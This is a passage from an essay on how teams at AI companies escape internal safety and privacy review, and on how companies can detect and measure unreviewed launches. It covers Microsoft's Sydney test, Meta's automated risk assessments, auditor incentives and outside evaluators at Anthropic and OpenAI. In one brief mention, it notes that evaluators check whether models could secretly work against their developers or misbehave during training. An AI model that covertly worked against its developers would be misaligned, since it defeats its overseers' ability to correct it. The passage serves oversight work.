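- **An end date.** The system switches off on that day unless someone outside the team agrees to extend the test.
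- **A stopping rule.** The team decides in advance which events will end the test early.
- **The ability to undo.** The team can withdraw the feature and reverse what it did.
- **Review on expansion.** More users, new permissions or a different model send the work to full review.

At the invented developer, a team might test whether customers will accept at least 95% of an assistant's draft e-mails without correcting them. It would give the assistant to 500 customers until 30 June, and the assistant wouldn't be able to send anything. The test would end at once if any draft contained another customer's data. A reviewer could check this plan in half an hour, and the team could start the next day.

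Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, a developer needs an approved plan to test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions. The test may last six months and can be extended once for six more, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

Microsoft's test in India does poorly by these standards, although the public record leaves some of them open.

| Condition | What happened in India |
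|---|---|
| Stated question | Microsoft said it had gathered "insights", which could describe almost any test |
| Cap on users and permissions | Microsoft named a country but no number of users |
| End date | Chat tests began in late 2020, and complaints about Sydney date from November 2022 |
| Stopping rule | The new Bing launched less than three months after a user reported threatening replies |
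| Ability to undo | Microsoft could switch off the chatbot but could not recall the conversations that users had published |
| Review on expansion | Microsoft tested GPT-4 without the safety board's approval |

The first two rows are weak evidence, because Microsoft may have had a written question and a cap that it never made public. The fourth is also ambiguous, because the people who ran the test may not have seen the one complaint on a forum. thezvi argues that the episode can't be fully undone, because the idea of Sydney entered the text that developers use to train later models. But much of the text about Sydney must have come from press coverage of the public launch, so the test in India was only partly responsible.

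The last row shows the clearest failure. To avoid it, someone only had to notice that the test now used a different model, without judging how risky GPT-4 was. If Microsoft's software had tied permission for the test to a particular model, switching to GPT-4 would have stopped the test until the safety board approved it.

Software also needs to enforce the end date, because people rarely volunteer to close a test that is going well. The invented developer could have every experimental feature switch off automatically after 60 days, with one extension allowed. A team that then asks for an exception because customers would be upset to lose the feature has shown that it is running a product. Switching the feature off without warning could harm those customers, so the developer should tell them the end date when they join and send any feature it wants to keep to full review at least 15 working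 days before that date.

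## Work that specialists never see

A team can describe its launch honestly and report the right number of users, but still avoid full scrutiny from the people most likely to object by involving them too late or showing them too little of the work.

Suppose a product team at an AI company lets the company's assistant remember what customers said in earlier conversations. On a phone call with no specialist present, the engineers decide that everyone who uses an account will share its memories, and nobody takes notes. The team invites a safety specialist two days before launch, when the company has already paid for advertising. She can still ask for a warning message, but she will struggle to get a redesign. The team asks a privacy lawyer whether it may keep conversations for 30 days, and he correctly says yes. Nobody asks him what happens if the assistant tells one person on a shared account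 what another said. A form asks whether the feature collects new personal data, and the team truthfully answers no, because the assistant reuses data it already has.

Everything the team said was true. An investigator would later find a lawyer's approval and a completed form, but no record of who had thought about shared accounts.

The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar omission in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong manufacturer bought one of SEB's deep fryers and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then asked a lawyer whether selling the copy would infringe any patents, without telling him it was a copy. The lawyer's search missed SEB's patent, and he found no infringement. The court held that the manufacturer had been wilfully blind. Under its test, a person is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps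 to avoid learning it.

A company could use the same test for its own reviews. A team that left shared accounts out of its question to the lawyer circumvented review if its members had discussed them, and made a mistake if they had never thought of them. The company can tell which happened only if somebody wrote the discussion down or is willing to describe it.

### What shadow IT research measures

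Researchers have studied hidden work most closely in the case of shadow IT, the unapproved technology that staff use for work. Some researchers call it "grey IT" or "feral systems". Alromaih, Flechais and Chalhoub (2024) write in *Beyond the Office Walls* that it ranges from simple spreadsheets to complex applications connected to the company's official systems, and that cloud services and subscriptions have made it more common.

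Shadow IT is hard to count, because an IT department can't list tools it doesn't know about. Researchers therefore often ask employees, who may not want to admit to breaking a rule. Alromaih and colleagues interviewed 20 remote workers about their security practices, for an average of 52 minutes each. They reworded sensitive questions so participants could answer from another person's point of view, and stopped interviewing when the last few interviews produced no significant new themes. Interviews like these are a good way to discover what kinds of workaround exist, but 20 volunteers can't show how common each one is.

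A 2019 literature review by Klotz, Kopper and colleagues sorted the causes of shadow IT into motivators, enablers and missing barriers. For example, a slow IT department gives staff a motive, a cheap online service gives them the means, and nobody checks what they install. The review also distinguished shadow IT from "business-managed IT", which a department runs for itself with the IT department's knowledge. The same spreadsheet could be either, so a company may be able to solve the problem by getting people to declare a tool, without taking it away.

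Shadow IT can help people work faster and try out ideas that the official systems don't support. It also shows the IT department what those systems lack, which is why the researchers who described shadow security in 2014 wanted security staff to learn from it. But it can expose confidential data, or leave a company dependent on a program that only one employee understands. The people who choose the tool get most of the benefit, while customers and colleagues bear much of the risk, so even an honest team is badly placed to judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

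The interviews with remote workers suggest that teams can also leave specialists out unintentionally. Employees learn a company's security rules partly through training and partly by talking to coworkers, and Alromaih and colleagues stress the importance of keeping up this informal contact when people work remotely. Product teams probably learn whom to consult in the same way. An engineer who sits near the privacy lawyer might mention a new feature over lunch, but when she works from home, she has to decide to write to him.

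### Staff who hide their use of AI

AI tools have made unapproved technology much easier to get. The largest academic survey of their use at work is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025), including more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events* page). KPMG sells advice on managing AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the university's researchers led the study.

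The anonymous survey asked employees how often they had done each of a list of things at work, on a scale from "never" to "very often". Fifty-seven per cent said they had not been open about using AI, for example by presenting its output as their own work or avoiding saying they had used it. Nearly half had uploaded company information, such as sales or customer data, to a public AI tool. Fifty-six per cent had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed.

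These percentages appear to include everyone who didn't answer "never", so a person who once kept quiet about using a chatbot counts the same as someone who hides it every day. The researchers also warn that people may have under-reported this behaviour. The figures are almost two years old, a long time for a technology whose use at work was growing quickly.

Employees at organisations that had banned generative AI were the most likely to report using AI against company policy, for example by uploading confidential or copyrighted material.

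| Employer's policy on generative AI | Employees reporting such use |
|---|---|
| Ban | 67% |
| Policy guiding its use | 56% |
| Employee unsure whether there is a policy | 38% |
| No policy | 33% |

The researchers say this suggests outright bans may be ineffective. HR Grapevine (2025) quoted Nicole Gillespie, who led the study, as saying, "If employers prohibit Gen AI, people hide what they're doing."

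The table is weak evidence for that, though it may be true. Any use breaks the rules under a ban, while an employee can hardly break a policy that doesn't exist. The percentages also appear to cover only employees who use AI. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 employees use AI and 20 of them upload confidential data, which is 33 per cent. The company then bans AI, and the more cautious users stop. If 15 people still use it and ten of them upload confidential data, the share rises to 67 per cent, although the ban has halved the number of people uploading it. Researchers would have to follow the same companies before and after they introduced a ban to find out what it does.

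People also have reasons other than a ban to hide AI use. Almost half of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use it. In the opinion piece *Why your colleagues stay silent about their ChatGPT use*, Anseel, a business school dean, suggests that people want assurance that their employer won't exploit the time they save or punish them for experimenting. Someone who finishes a report in an hour instead of a day may say nothing because she expects to be given seven more. A product team that passes review unusually quickly could have a similar worry if managers respond by bringing its next deadline forward.

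None of these figures estimates how many launches escape review. One employee can break a rule on passwords, USB sticks or AI alone, whereas a launch takes a whole team and the public sees the result. The team can't hide the product for long, but it can keep specialists from learning how the product works, or from learning that it is being built until it's too late for them to change it.

The two problems occur together when an engineer uses an unapproved AI tool to write part of a product. The product may go through every review on time, but the reviewers won't know to ask where the code came from or what confidential data the engineer gave the tool.

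### Specialists who depend on an invitation

For his book *Industry Unbound* (2021), law professor Ari Waldman did fieldwork and interviewed technology company employees to study how their companies handle privacy. He found that many privacy specialists cared about their work, but their companies steered it towards paperwork. Engineers often made important design decisions without consulting the specialists. Engineers also tended to understand privacy narrowly, for example as encryption. An engineer with that view could encrypt customers' data, believe she had dealt with privacy and see no reason to ask anyone whether the company should collect the data at all.

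Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed leading chief privacy officers and described companies in which privacy staff had real influence over the business. The findings may differ partly because of whom the researchers interviewed, since engineers can describe projects that a chief privacy officer never heard about. Waldman's method is better suited to finding cases where teams didn't consult privacy staff, though it doesn't show how common those cases are across the industry.

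In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues found a similar dependence when they interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers often had little formal power over a launch and had to persuade product teams to spend time on their concerns. The teams worked towards launch dates, and their companies rewarded measurable results, while the benefits of ethics work could rarely be measured. The workers also took a personal risk when they raised a problem, because the people whose cooperation they needed could come to see them as an obstacle.

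They also said frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Consultation can end this way without anyone deciding to end it. Suppose an ethics specialist spends a year getting to know a team's manager, who learns to call her before each design is final. The company then moves the manager to another division. His successor has never heard of the specialist and follows the written process, which doesn't mention her. To an outsider, the team appears to have started avoiding her.

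Ali and colleagues studied people whose advice was mostly optional, so their findings apply less directly to compulsory review. But even a reviewer who can block a launch relies on the team to tell her what the product does, and a team that resents her can answer her questions without volunteering anything else.

Specialists may also miss work because they have left the company. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, five months after the company agreed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to strengthen its privacy and security programme. He soon dismissed about half the staff, and several senior privacy and security officials resigned. In November, Twitter launched a new version of its subscription service, Twitter Blue, which let people buy the check mark that had previously shown an account was authentic. The Verge reported that the company had disregarded its normal privacy and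 security review and that a team of specialists had examined the risks only the night before the launch. A company lawyer warned colleagues that engineers would now have to certify for themselves that their work complied with the FTC's order.

In a September 2023 court filing, the US government cited testimony from former employees that Twitter had launched the service so fast that the security and privacy review did not follow the company's own process. The government was opposing a request by Twitter, by then called X, to end the order and excuse Musk from testifying. X said that bias had tainted the FTC's investigation. The judge rejected X's request that November, but his decision didn't establish how each review had gone.

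Impostors quickly bought check marks and posed as well-known companies, and Twitter suspended sign-ups within days. A proper review might not have prevented this. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that the company's safety staff had warned of impersonation before the launch. They knew enough about that risk but lacked the power to stop it. A review held the night before a launch can find a risk but leaves no time to build a safeguard.

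### Meta's automated risk assessments

A company can also replace the conversation between a team and its reviewers with a questionnaire. Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments, according to internal documents described in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025). Until then, people had done almost all of its privacy and integrity reviews (integrity includes violent content and false information), and a team could not release an update to billions of users until the reviewers approved it.

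Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and, in most cases, receives an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies risks and lists requirements to address them. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met the requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new risks or where the team wants more advice, but the product team would decide whether to request human review.

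Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't reward them for prioritizing privacy. He said some past self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive said that faster launches with less scrutiny would increase risk.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It said it audited the automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed. It told reporters it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*.

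The internal documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. That doesn't contradict its defence, since many decisions in those areas may be trivial. But somebody has to decide that a project is low-risk before it can skip human review, and under the process NPR described, that judgement depends heavily on the product team's answers. If auditors check only whether the decision follows from those answers, they will miss an incomplete description. To catch one, they would have to compare the answers with the product.

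Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, object to the use of AI itself. Writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, they argue that AI replicates patterns from past assessments, so it would miss new kinds of risk and approve whatever Meta had approved before. They also say it cannot judge the social setting in which people will use a product.

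Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji's claim that AI can't identify new risks is too strong. A model that has read hundreds of privacy laws may notice a conflict that one tired reviewer would miss. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years working on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that a company needs more AI to be both fast and careful, as long as people check it. Their argument about past approvals is better. If Meta's reviewers were too lenient with chatbots for teenagers, a system that learned from their decisions could repeat that leniency thousands of times. Publishing the assessments, as Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji want, would let outsiders look for such errors.

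In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk team, leaving fewer people who could notice when a product team had left something out. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, told staff in a memo that moving from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more automated process had produced more accurate and reliable results, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Radical Compliance, in *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, doubts that AI was the main reason for the cuts, because the published parts of the memo mention automation but not AI, and Meta had hired too many people in the early 2020s. The cuts seemed to affect the teams responsible for meeting Meta's 2019 settlement with the FTC, which requires independent privacy audits every other year until 2039.

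The programme has since expanded. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (Protti, 2026) describes a company-wide risk review that covers privacy, safety and security, with tens of thousands of reviews a year. Protti writes that in most cases AI does a first pass and experts double-check for accuracy, and that Meta wants a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default". He doesn't say whether an expert checks every decision before launch or only some afterwards. He says the results are clear, but gives no figures for how many risks the system finds or misses.

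Two features he describes could have opposite effects on hidden work. The system scans product proposals and looks for problems while engineers are still writing code. Checking the code can reveal a feature that the team left out of its answers, weeks before a human reviewer would normally get involved. But the system also fills in parts of the review documents in advance. This saves hours of dull work and may make the forms more accurate, but an engineer can accept a wrong answer without thinking about the question, and afterwards nobody can tell whether she knew it was wrong.

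Meta could test the system on old launches with known problems, after removing those problems from the teams' answers. If the system still found most of them from the code and design documents, it could catch problems that teams leave out of a questionnaire. If it found few, Meta's reviews would still depend on what teams chose to mention.

### Signs that nobody asked

A team that leaves specialists out creates few records of doing so, but traces remain in the records it keeps for other purposes.

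**Late tickets.** Teams request a review by opening a ticket in the review system. At the invented developer, a review takes 15 working days, so a team that opens a ticket three days before launch is asking the reviewers to rush or to take the blame for a delay. The team may have only just learned the launch date, which an auditor can check by looking at what else it arranged. If it ordered translations and booked an advertising campaign six weeks earlier, it already knew the date and left the review until last.

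**Identical form answers.** Identical answers on two forms are only weak evidence that a team didn't consider the new product, because similar products deserve similar answers and software that fills in forms produces the same wording for honest and careless teams. Copied mistakes are stronger evidence, such as the name of an old product or a reference to a database that the company has closed. The developer could also add a question whose answer has to change each time, such as "What was the hardest decision in this design, and who disagreed?"

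**Many launches and no questions.** Suppose the developer's 1,000 changes a year come from 40 teams with 25 changes each, and teams on average ask a specialist about one change in 20. Even if the teams were equally willing to ask, each would have a 28 per cent chance of asking nothing all year, so about 11 would ask nothing by chance. Silence from a team with 25 changes therefore means little. A team with 100 changes would have less than a 1 per cent chance of asking nothing. If it did ask nothing, it might have its own expert or do unusually simple work, so the next step is for a specialist to visit and ask what it is building.

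**News from outside.** A specialist sometimes first hears of a launch from a newspaper, a customer or the company's own advertising. This is the clearest sign that nobody consulted her, but the launch may not have needed her review, or a colleague may have been consulted and forgotten to tell her. Someone in the review department could spend an hour each month comparing the company's public announcements with its review files. For each launch without a file, that person could ask the team when it first considered consulting a specialist, then look for messages from that week.

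## Measuring how much work escapes review

A company can find individual unreviewed launches by comparing announcements with review files, but it can't learn from this how many others there were. The invented developer's review records would be the same whether it had 17 unreviewed launches a year or 85, so an estimate has to use evidence from outside the review system. A bunching test can't provide that estimate, because it shows only that teams respond to a threshold.

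The developer should start with records its teams already create. It can then audit a sample of the changes teams declared out of scope, estimate how many launches both methods missed, and check that the approvals on file are real.

### Matching review files against other records

A team that skips review still has to run its model somewhere, give it permissions and turn it on for users. Each step leaves a record that the developer can compare with its list of reviews.

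| Record | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Computing use | Training runs and heavily used models with no review file | New powers that need little computing, and work on outside cloud accounts |
| Model register (a list of the model versions a company has built) | Models in use that reviewers never saw | Unregistered models, and new uses of a registered one |
| Access permissions | New powers to act, and internal models that can change the company's code | A more capable model with the same permissions |
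| Feature switches (settings that turn a function on for chosen users) | Launches that outgrew their limits, and tests that never ended | Changes released without a switch |
| Release notes | Features the company announced to customers | Internal use, and changes described only as "improvements" |
| Purchases | Outside AI tools and cloud accounts | Free tools, and anything staff paid for themselves |

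Most of the mismatches will probably be harmless. Suppose the feature switches show 130 features that reached more than 10,000 users last year, and 100 of them share an identifier with a review file. Someone has to look into the other 30, and might find that 18 went through review under an older name, five never reached 10,000 people because the system counted devices rather than people, and seven had no review. Teams can change a product's name, so review files should also record the code's identifier.

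Regulators have similar trouble working out who should have come to them. When Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the regulator had no definitive list of the plants that needed an audit. The researchers picked 633 likely plants, but learned from details of what each plant made that only 473 needed one. Of those 473, 28 per cent submitted no audit in the first year of the study and 33 per cent in the second. Some had closed or changed their products. Others disputed that the rule covered them, or risked a penalty.

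### Auditing changes that teams declared out of scope

A specialist has to examine a change to determine whether the team judged its scope correctly, because matching can't show this. She could draw 60 of the developer's 850 out-of-scope declarations at random and work out from the software what each change did, before she reads the team's explanation.

If three of the 60 declarations are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5 per cent, or about 43 of the 850 changes. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 14 per cent, or from 9 changes to 118. A sample of 60 would contain three or more wrong declarations only about one time in 40 if the true rate were at the bottom of that range, and three or fewer equally rarely if it were at the top.

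Both 17 and 85 fall inside the interval, so 60 checks would not show which case the developer is in. If the developer checked 240 declarations and found 12 wrong, the interval would narrow to roughly 3 to 9 per cent, which excludes both numbers. At two hours a check, the larger audit would take 480 hours instead of 120.

If a sample of 60 declarations contains no wrong ones, the true rate of wrong declarations could still be about 5 per cent, by the same 3 ÷ n rule that applies to a test without injuries.

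When wrong declarations are rare, the auditor's mistakes can make up a large share of her findings. If she marks one in 50 correct declarations as wrong, she will produce about one false finding in a sample of 60, which could be one of her three findings. A second specialist should therefore re-examine every declaration she marks as wrong.

The developer may also want to sample risky work more heavily. Suppose 100 of the 850 changes replaced a model or altered its permissions. A simple random sample of 60 would include only about seven of them. The auditor could instead take 30 from the 100 risky changes and 30 from the other 750. If six of the 30 risky changes and one of the 30 others were wrongly declared, she would estimate 20 wrong declarations among the 100 and 25 among the 750, or 45 in all. She has to estimate each group separately because risky changes make up half of her sample but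 less than an eighth of the total. Dividing all seven mistakes by 60 would give 12 per cent, or 99 changes, which is far too high.

Sampling risky work more heavily makes the estimated total less precise, because each mistake found in the larger group now represents 25 changes, and finding one more or one fewer shifts the total considerably. For the most precise total, statisticians sample each group in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation. With these error rates, that would mean taking about 14 of the 60 from the risky group. Taking more makes sense if the developer cares more about finding dangerous launches while it can still withdraw them than about the exact total.

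### Estimating what nobody has found

An audit of declarations can't find launches that nobody declared. The developer can estimate how many there are with a method biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked. If 40 per cent is, the first catch probably took about 40 per cent of the fish in the lake.

Suppose computing logs reveal 40 projects that should have gone through review and didn't, interviews with staff reveal 30, and 12 projects appear in both. The developer knows of 40 + 30 − 12, or 58 projects. The logs contain 12 of the 30 projects from the interviews, or 40 per cent, which suggests about 100 projects in total. The Chapman formula makes a small correction for chance when the numbers are low:

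(40 + 1) × (30 + 1) ÷ (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 97

About 39 projects would then remain undiscovered. The standard deviation of this estimate is about 16, so a total of anywhere from 65 to 129 projects would be plausible even if the method's assumptions held exactly. Some of these projects are probably also among the 43 wrong declarations, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

The main assumption is independence, meaning that a project in the logs is no more likely than any other to come up in an interview. That is doubtful here, because a large project uses more computing power and more people know about it. The following numbers would give exactly the counts in the example:

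| Projects | True number | In the logs | In the interviews | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 30 | 18 | 15 | 9 |
| Small | 110 | 22 | 15 | 3 |
| All | 140 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The developer would still calculate 97, although the true number is 140. Large projects make up most of the overlap, which makes both sources look more thorough than they are. Applying the formula to each group separately gives 29 large projects and 91 small ones, or 120 in all. This is closer, but an estimate based on an overlap of three projects is unreliable. With a third source, such as confidential staff reports, an analyst could also test whether any two sources overlap more than independent sources would.

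The estimate can also be too high. This happens if interviewers concentrate on teams that use little computing power, because the two lists will then overlap too little, or if a project has different names in the two lists and nobody notices. Missing two of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 97 to about 115. No version of the formula covers a project that neither source could ever find, such as one run on a private cloud account by people who would never mention it.

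### Checking claimed approvals

The methods described so far count a launch as reviewed if its file contains an approval. Someone should also check that the approval was actually given. According to Gizmodo, Altman claimed that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but this proved false when an OpenAI board member, apparently Helen Toner, asked for the documentation.

OpenAI and Altman have answered her wider criticisms. In 2024, the company said it was "disappointed that Miss Toner continues to revisit these issues" and pointed to an independent review, which had concluded that concerns about product safety were not the reason the board fired Altman (Fortune, 2024). At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer confronted Altman with board members' accusations of dishonesty. Altman mostly asked the lawyer to direct him to specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of the accusations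 (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Neither answer addresses the two enhancements that lacked approval, though someone may have misinformed Altman.

One of the three approvals was real, so a director who asked only whether the safety board had approved "the GPT-4 enhancements" might have received a yes. An auditor should list each item separately and ask the approver, not the launch team, for the decision, its date, the model version and any limit on users, because a real approval may cover an older model or a smaller launch. If each check takes five minutes, the invented developer could check all 150 of its approvals in about 12 hours a year.

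### Auditors who depend on the people they audit

The methods so far rely on auditors to report what they find. In Gujarat, a court had required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits since 1996, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors had presumably skipped some measurements.

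The researchers sent independent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same plants. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of the plants as within the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but the colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Most of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, while few of the colleges' did. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

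In a two-year experiment, the researchers changed the arrangement for a random half of the 473 plants:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- The colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

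Auditors of these plants were about 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest auditors. The plants also polluted less, especially the dirtiest ones, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

The reform reduced false reporting but did not end it. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they couldn't measure the effect of each part, although they found non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, a plant could bribe an assigned auditor, and if plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still gain business from a reputation for leniency.

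An AI company could copy most of this for internal audit. A central office would assign auditors to product teams and pay them from its own budget, and product directors would have no say in the auditors' bonuses or next jobs. A second auditor would repeat a fifth of the audits. Bonuses should reward accuracy rather than the number of faults found, because an auditor who earns more for each fault has a reason to invent some.

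Repeat checks would reveal less about scope decisions than they did about pollution. A fifth of 60 audits is 12, and if 5 per cent of declarations are wrong, those 12 will usually contain one wrong declaration or none, so the developer would learn little about whether its auditors miss things. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme that might help, in which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the employee reports it. The developer could secretly add ten declarations it knows to be wrong to those the auditors check, and count how many they catch. The planted cases should be clear, because two honest specialists may disagree about scope more than two instruments' smoke readings differ.

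The new rules made auditors more honest, but plants under them were about as likely to submit an audit as other plants. Even a company that trusts its auditors therefore has reason to match records and estimate how many cases they never see.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord that included a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

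The two companies then negotiated over what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should report key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

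Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The arrangement resembles the old one in Gujarat, except that Accenture could lose its joint business with Anthropic as well as the audit fee.

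The arrangement with METR is stronger. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and if it removes narrowly defined details, METR can object in public without revealing them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic also encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague. Other evaluators have weaker arrangements. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

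OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. They get access to some of the resources its researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But each has a narrow task:

- Apollo Research will spend four months on whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
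- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

This falls short of what an employee can see. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages, and Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with staff the company hasn't approved in advance. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it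 expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues more harshly that no assessment is independent if the company decides much of what outsiders may investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. According to the article, the three outside researchers who earlier investigated the attack on Hugging Face had only six days at OpenAI's offices and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or missing key details.

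Both companies still choose their evaluators, a choice that Gujarat's experiment took away from the plants. Evaluators chosen this way can still be critical. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on AI research and development, partly because it relied on a weak survey of how staff use the company's models. Anthropic gave METR far greater access five months later. Even so, evaluators know that a company can decline to renew its agreement with a critical evaluator, which puts pressure on them to be lenient. An industry body that assigned evaluators and paid them from a common fund would remove most of this pressure.

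thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. The assessments therefore won't show how many launches escape review. METR's terms at Anthropic do let it report on safety practices. An evaluator with that freedom could ask for the list of changes that teams declared out of scope, select the sample of 60 itself and publish the result. A result such as "three of 60 were wrong" reveals no trade secrets, so the company would have little reason to redact it.

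### The cost of monitoring staff

Measurement can also damage the trust it depends on. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Companies have to protect their secrets, and outsiders can't tell from these statements whether the dismissals were fair. Either way, the fear Balesni describes would make staff less useful to an auditor.

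Most record matching needs no surveillance of individuals. Computing logs, permissions and feature switches describe systems, and an auditor can search them by project without opening anyone's messages. She needs messages only when she has found an unreviewed launch and wants to know why it happened. Even then, she can start with the project's shared channel, and searching anything more personal should require approval from someone outside the team's management. These limits mean she will miss some evidence, and a team that planned its evasion in private messages might appear to have made a mistake.

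Wider surveillance could also make the estimate too low. Suppose staff at the invented developer learn that auditors read their messages, and they stop mentioning projects that the company doesn't already know about. The interviews now reveal 15 projects instead of 30, ten of which are also among the 40 in the logs. The Chapman formula gives about 59 projects, down from 97. Managers might conclude that surveillance had cut avoidance by 39 per cent, even though the same number of projects had escaped review.

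## Making review easier to pass through than to avoid

A company that knows launches are escaping review probably needs both to make review quicker and easier for teams and to build a release system that blocks unreviewed launches. Suppose the invented developer builds such a lock, and it catches all 85 of the changes its teams wrongly declare out of scope. Its reviewers, who have time for 150 reviews a year, now receive 235. After 12 months they have a backlog of 85 launches, nearly seven months' work, and teams with deadlines are looking for ways around the lock. Without a lock, though, even fast review gives a team that expects a refusal little reason to submit its launch.

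### Surveys of outside approval

The best-known evidence on the burden of review comes from ordinary software development. Many companies require a change advisory board, a group outside the team, to approve changes before release. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group now part of Google Cloud, has surveyed software workers about these boards.

DORA's *2014 State of DevOps Report*, based on more than 9,200 responses, found that outside approval was associated with much slower delivery. It made no difference to how quickly teams recovered from failures and had a "negligible" effect on how many changes failed. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, called outside approval worse than having no approval process. The book relied on surveys from 2014 to 2017, according to Yates's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. *Management Practices for Software*,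 a set of notes on the book, reports that teams did better with peer review or no approval process. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance.

DORA's annual report *Accelerate* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people about how their organisation approved changes and how well it delivered software. DORA had no list of everyone in the field, so it advertised the survey online and asked people to pass it on. Respondents whose significant changes needed approval from a board or senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that this approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Respondents who understood the approval process and were confident they could get through it in good time were 1.8 times more likely to be in the highest-performing group.

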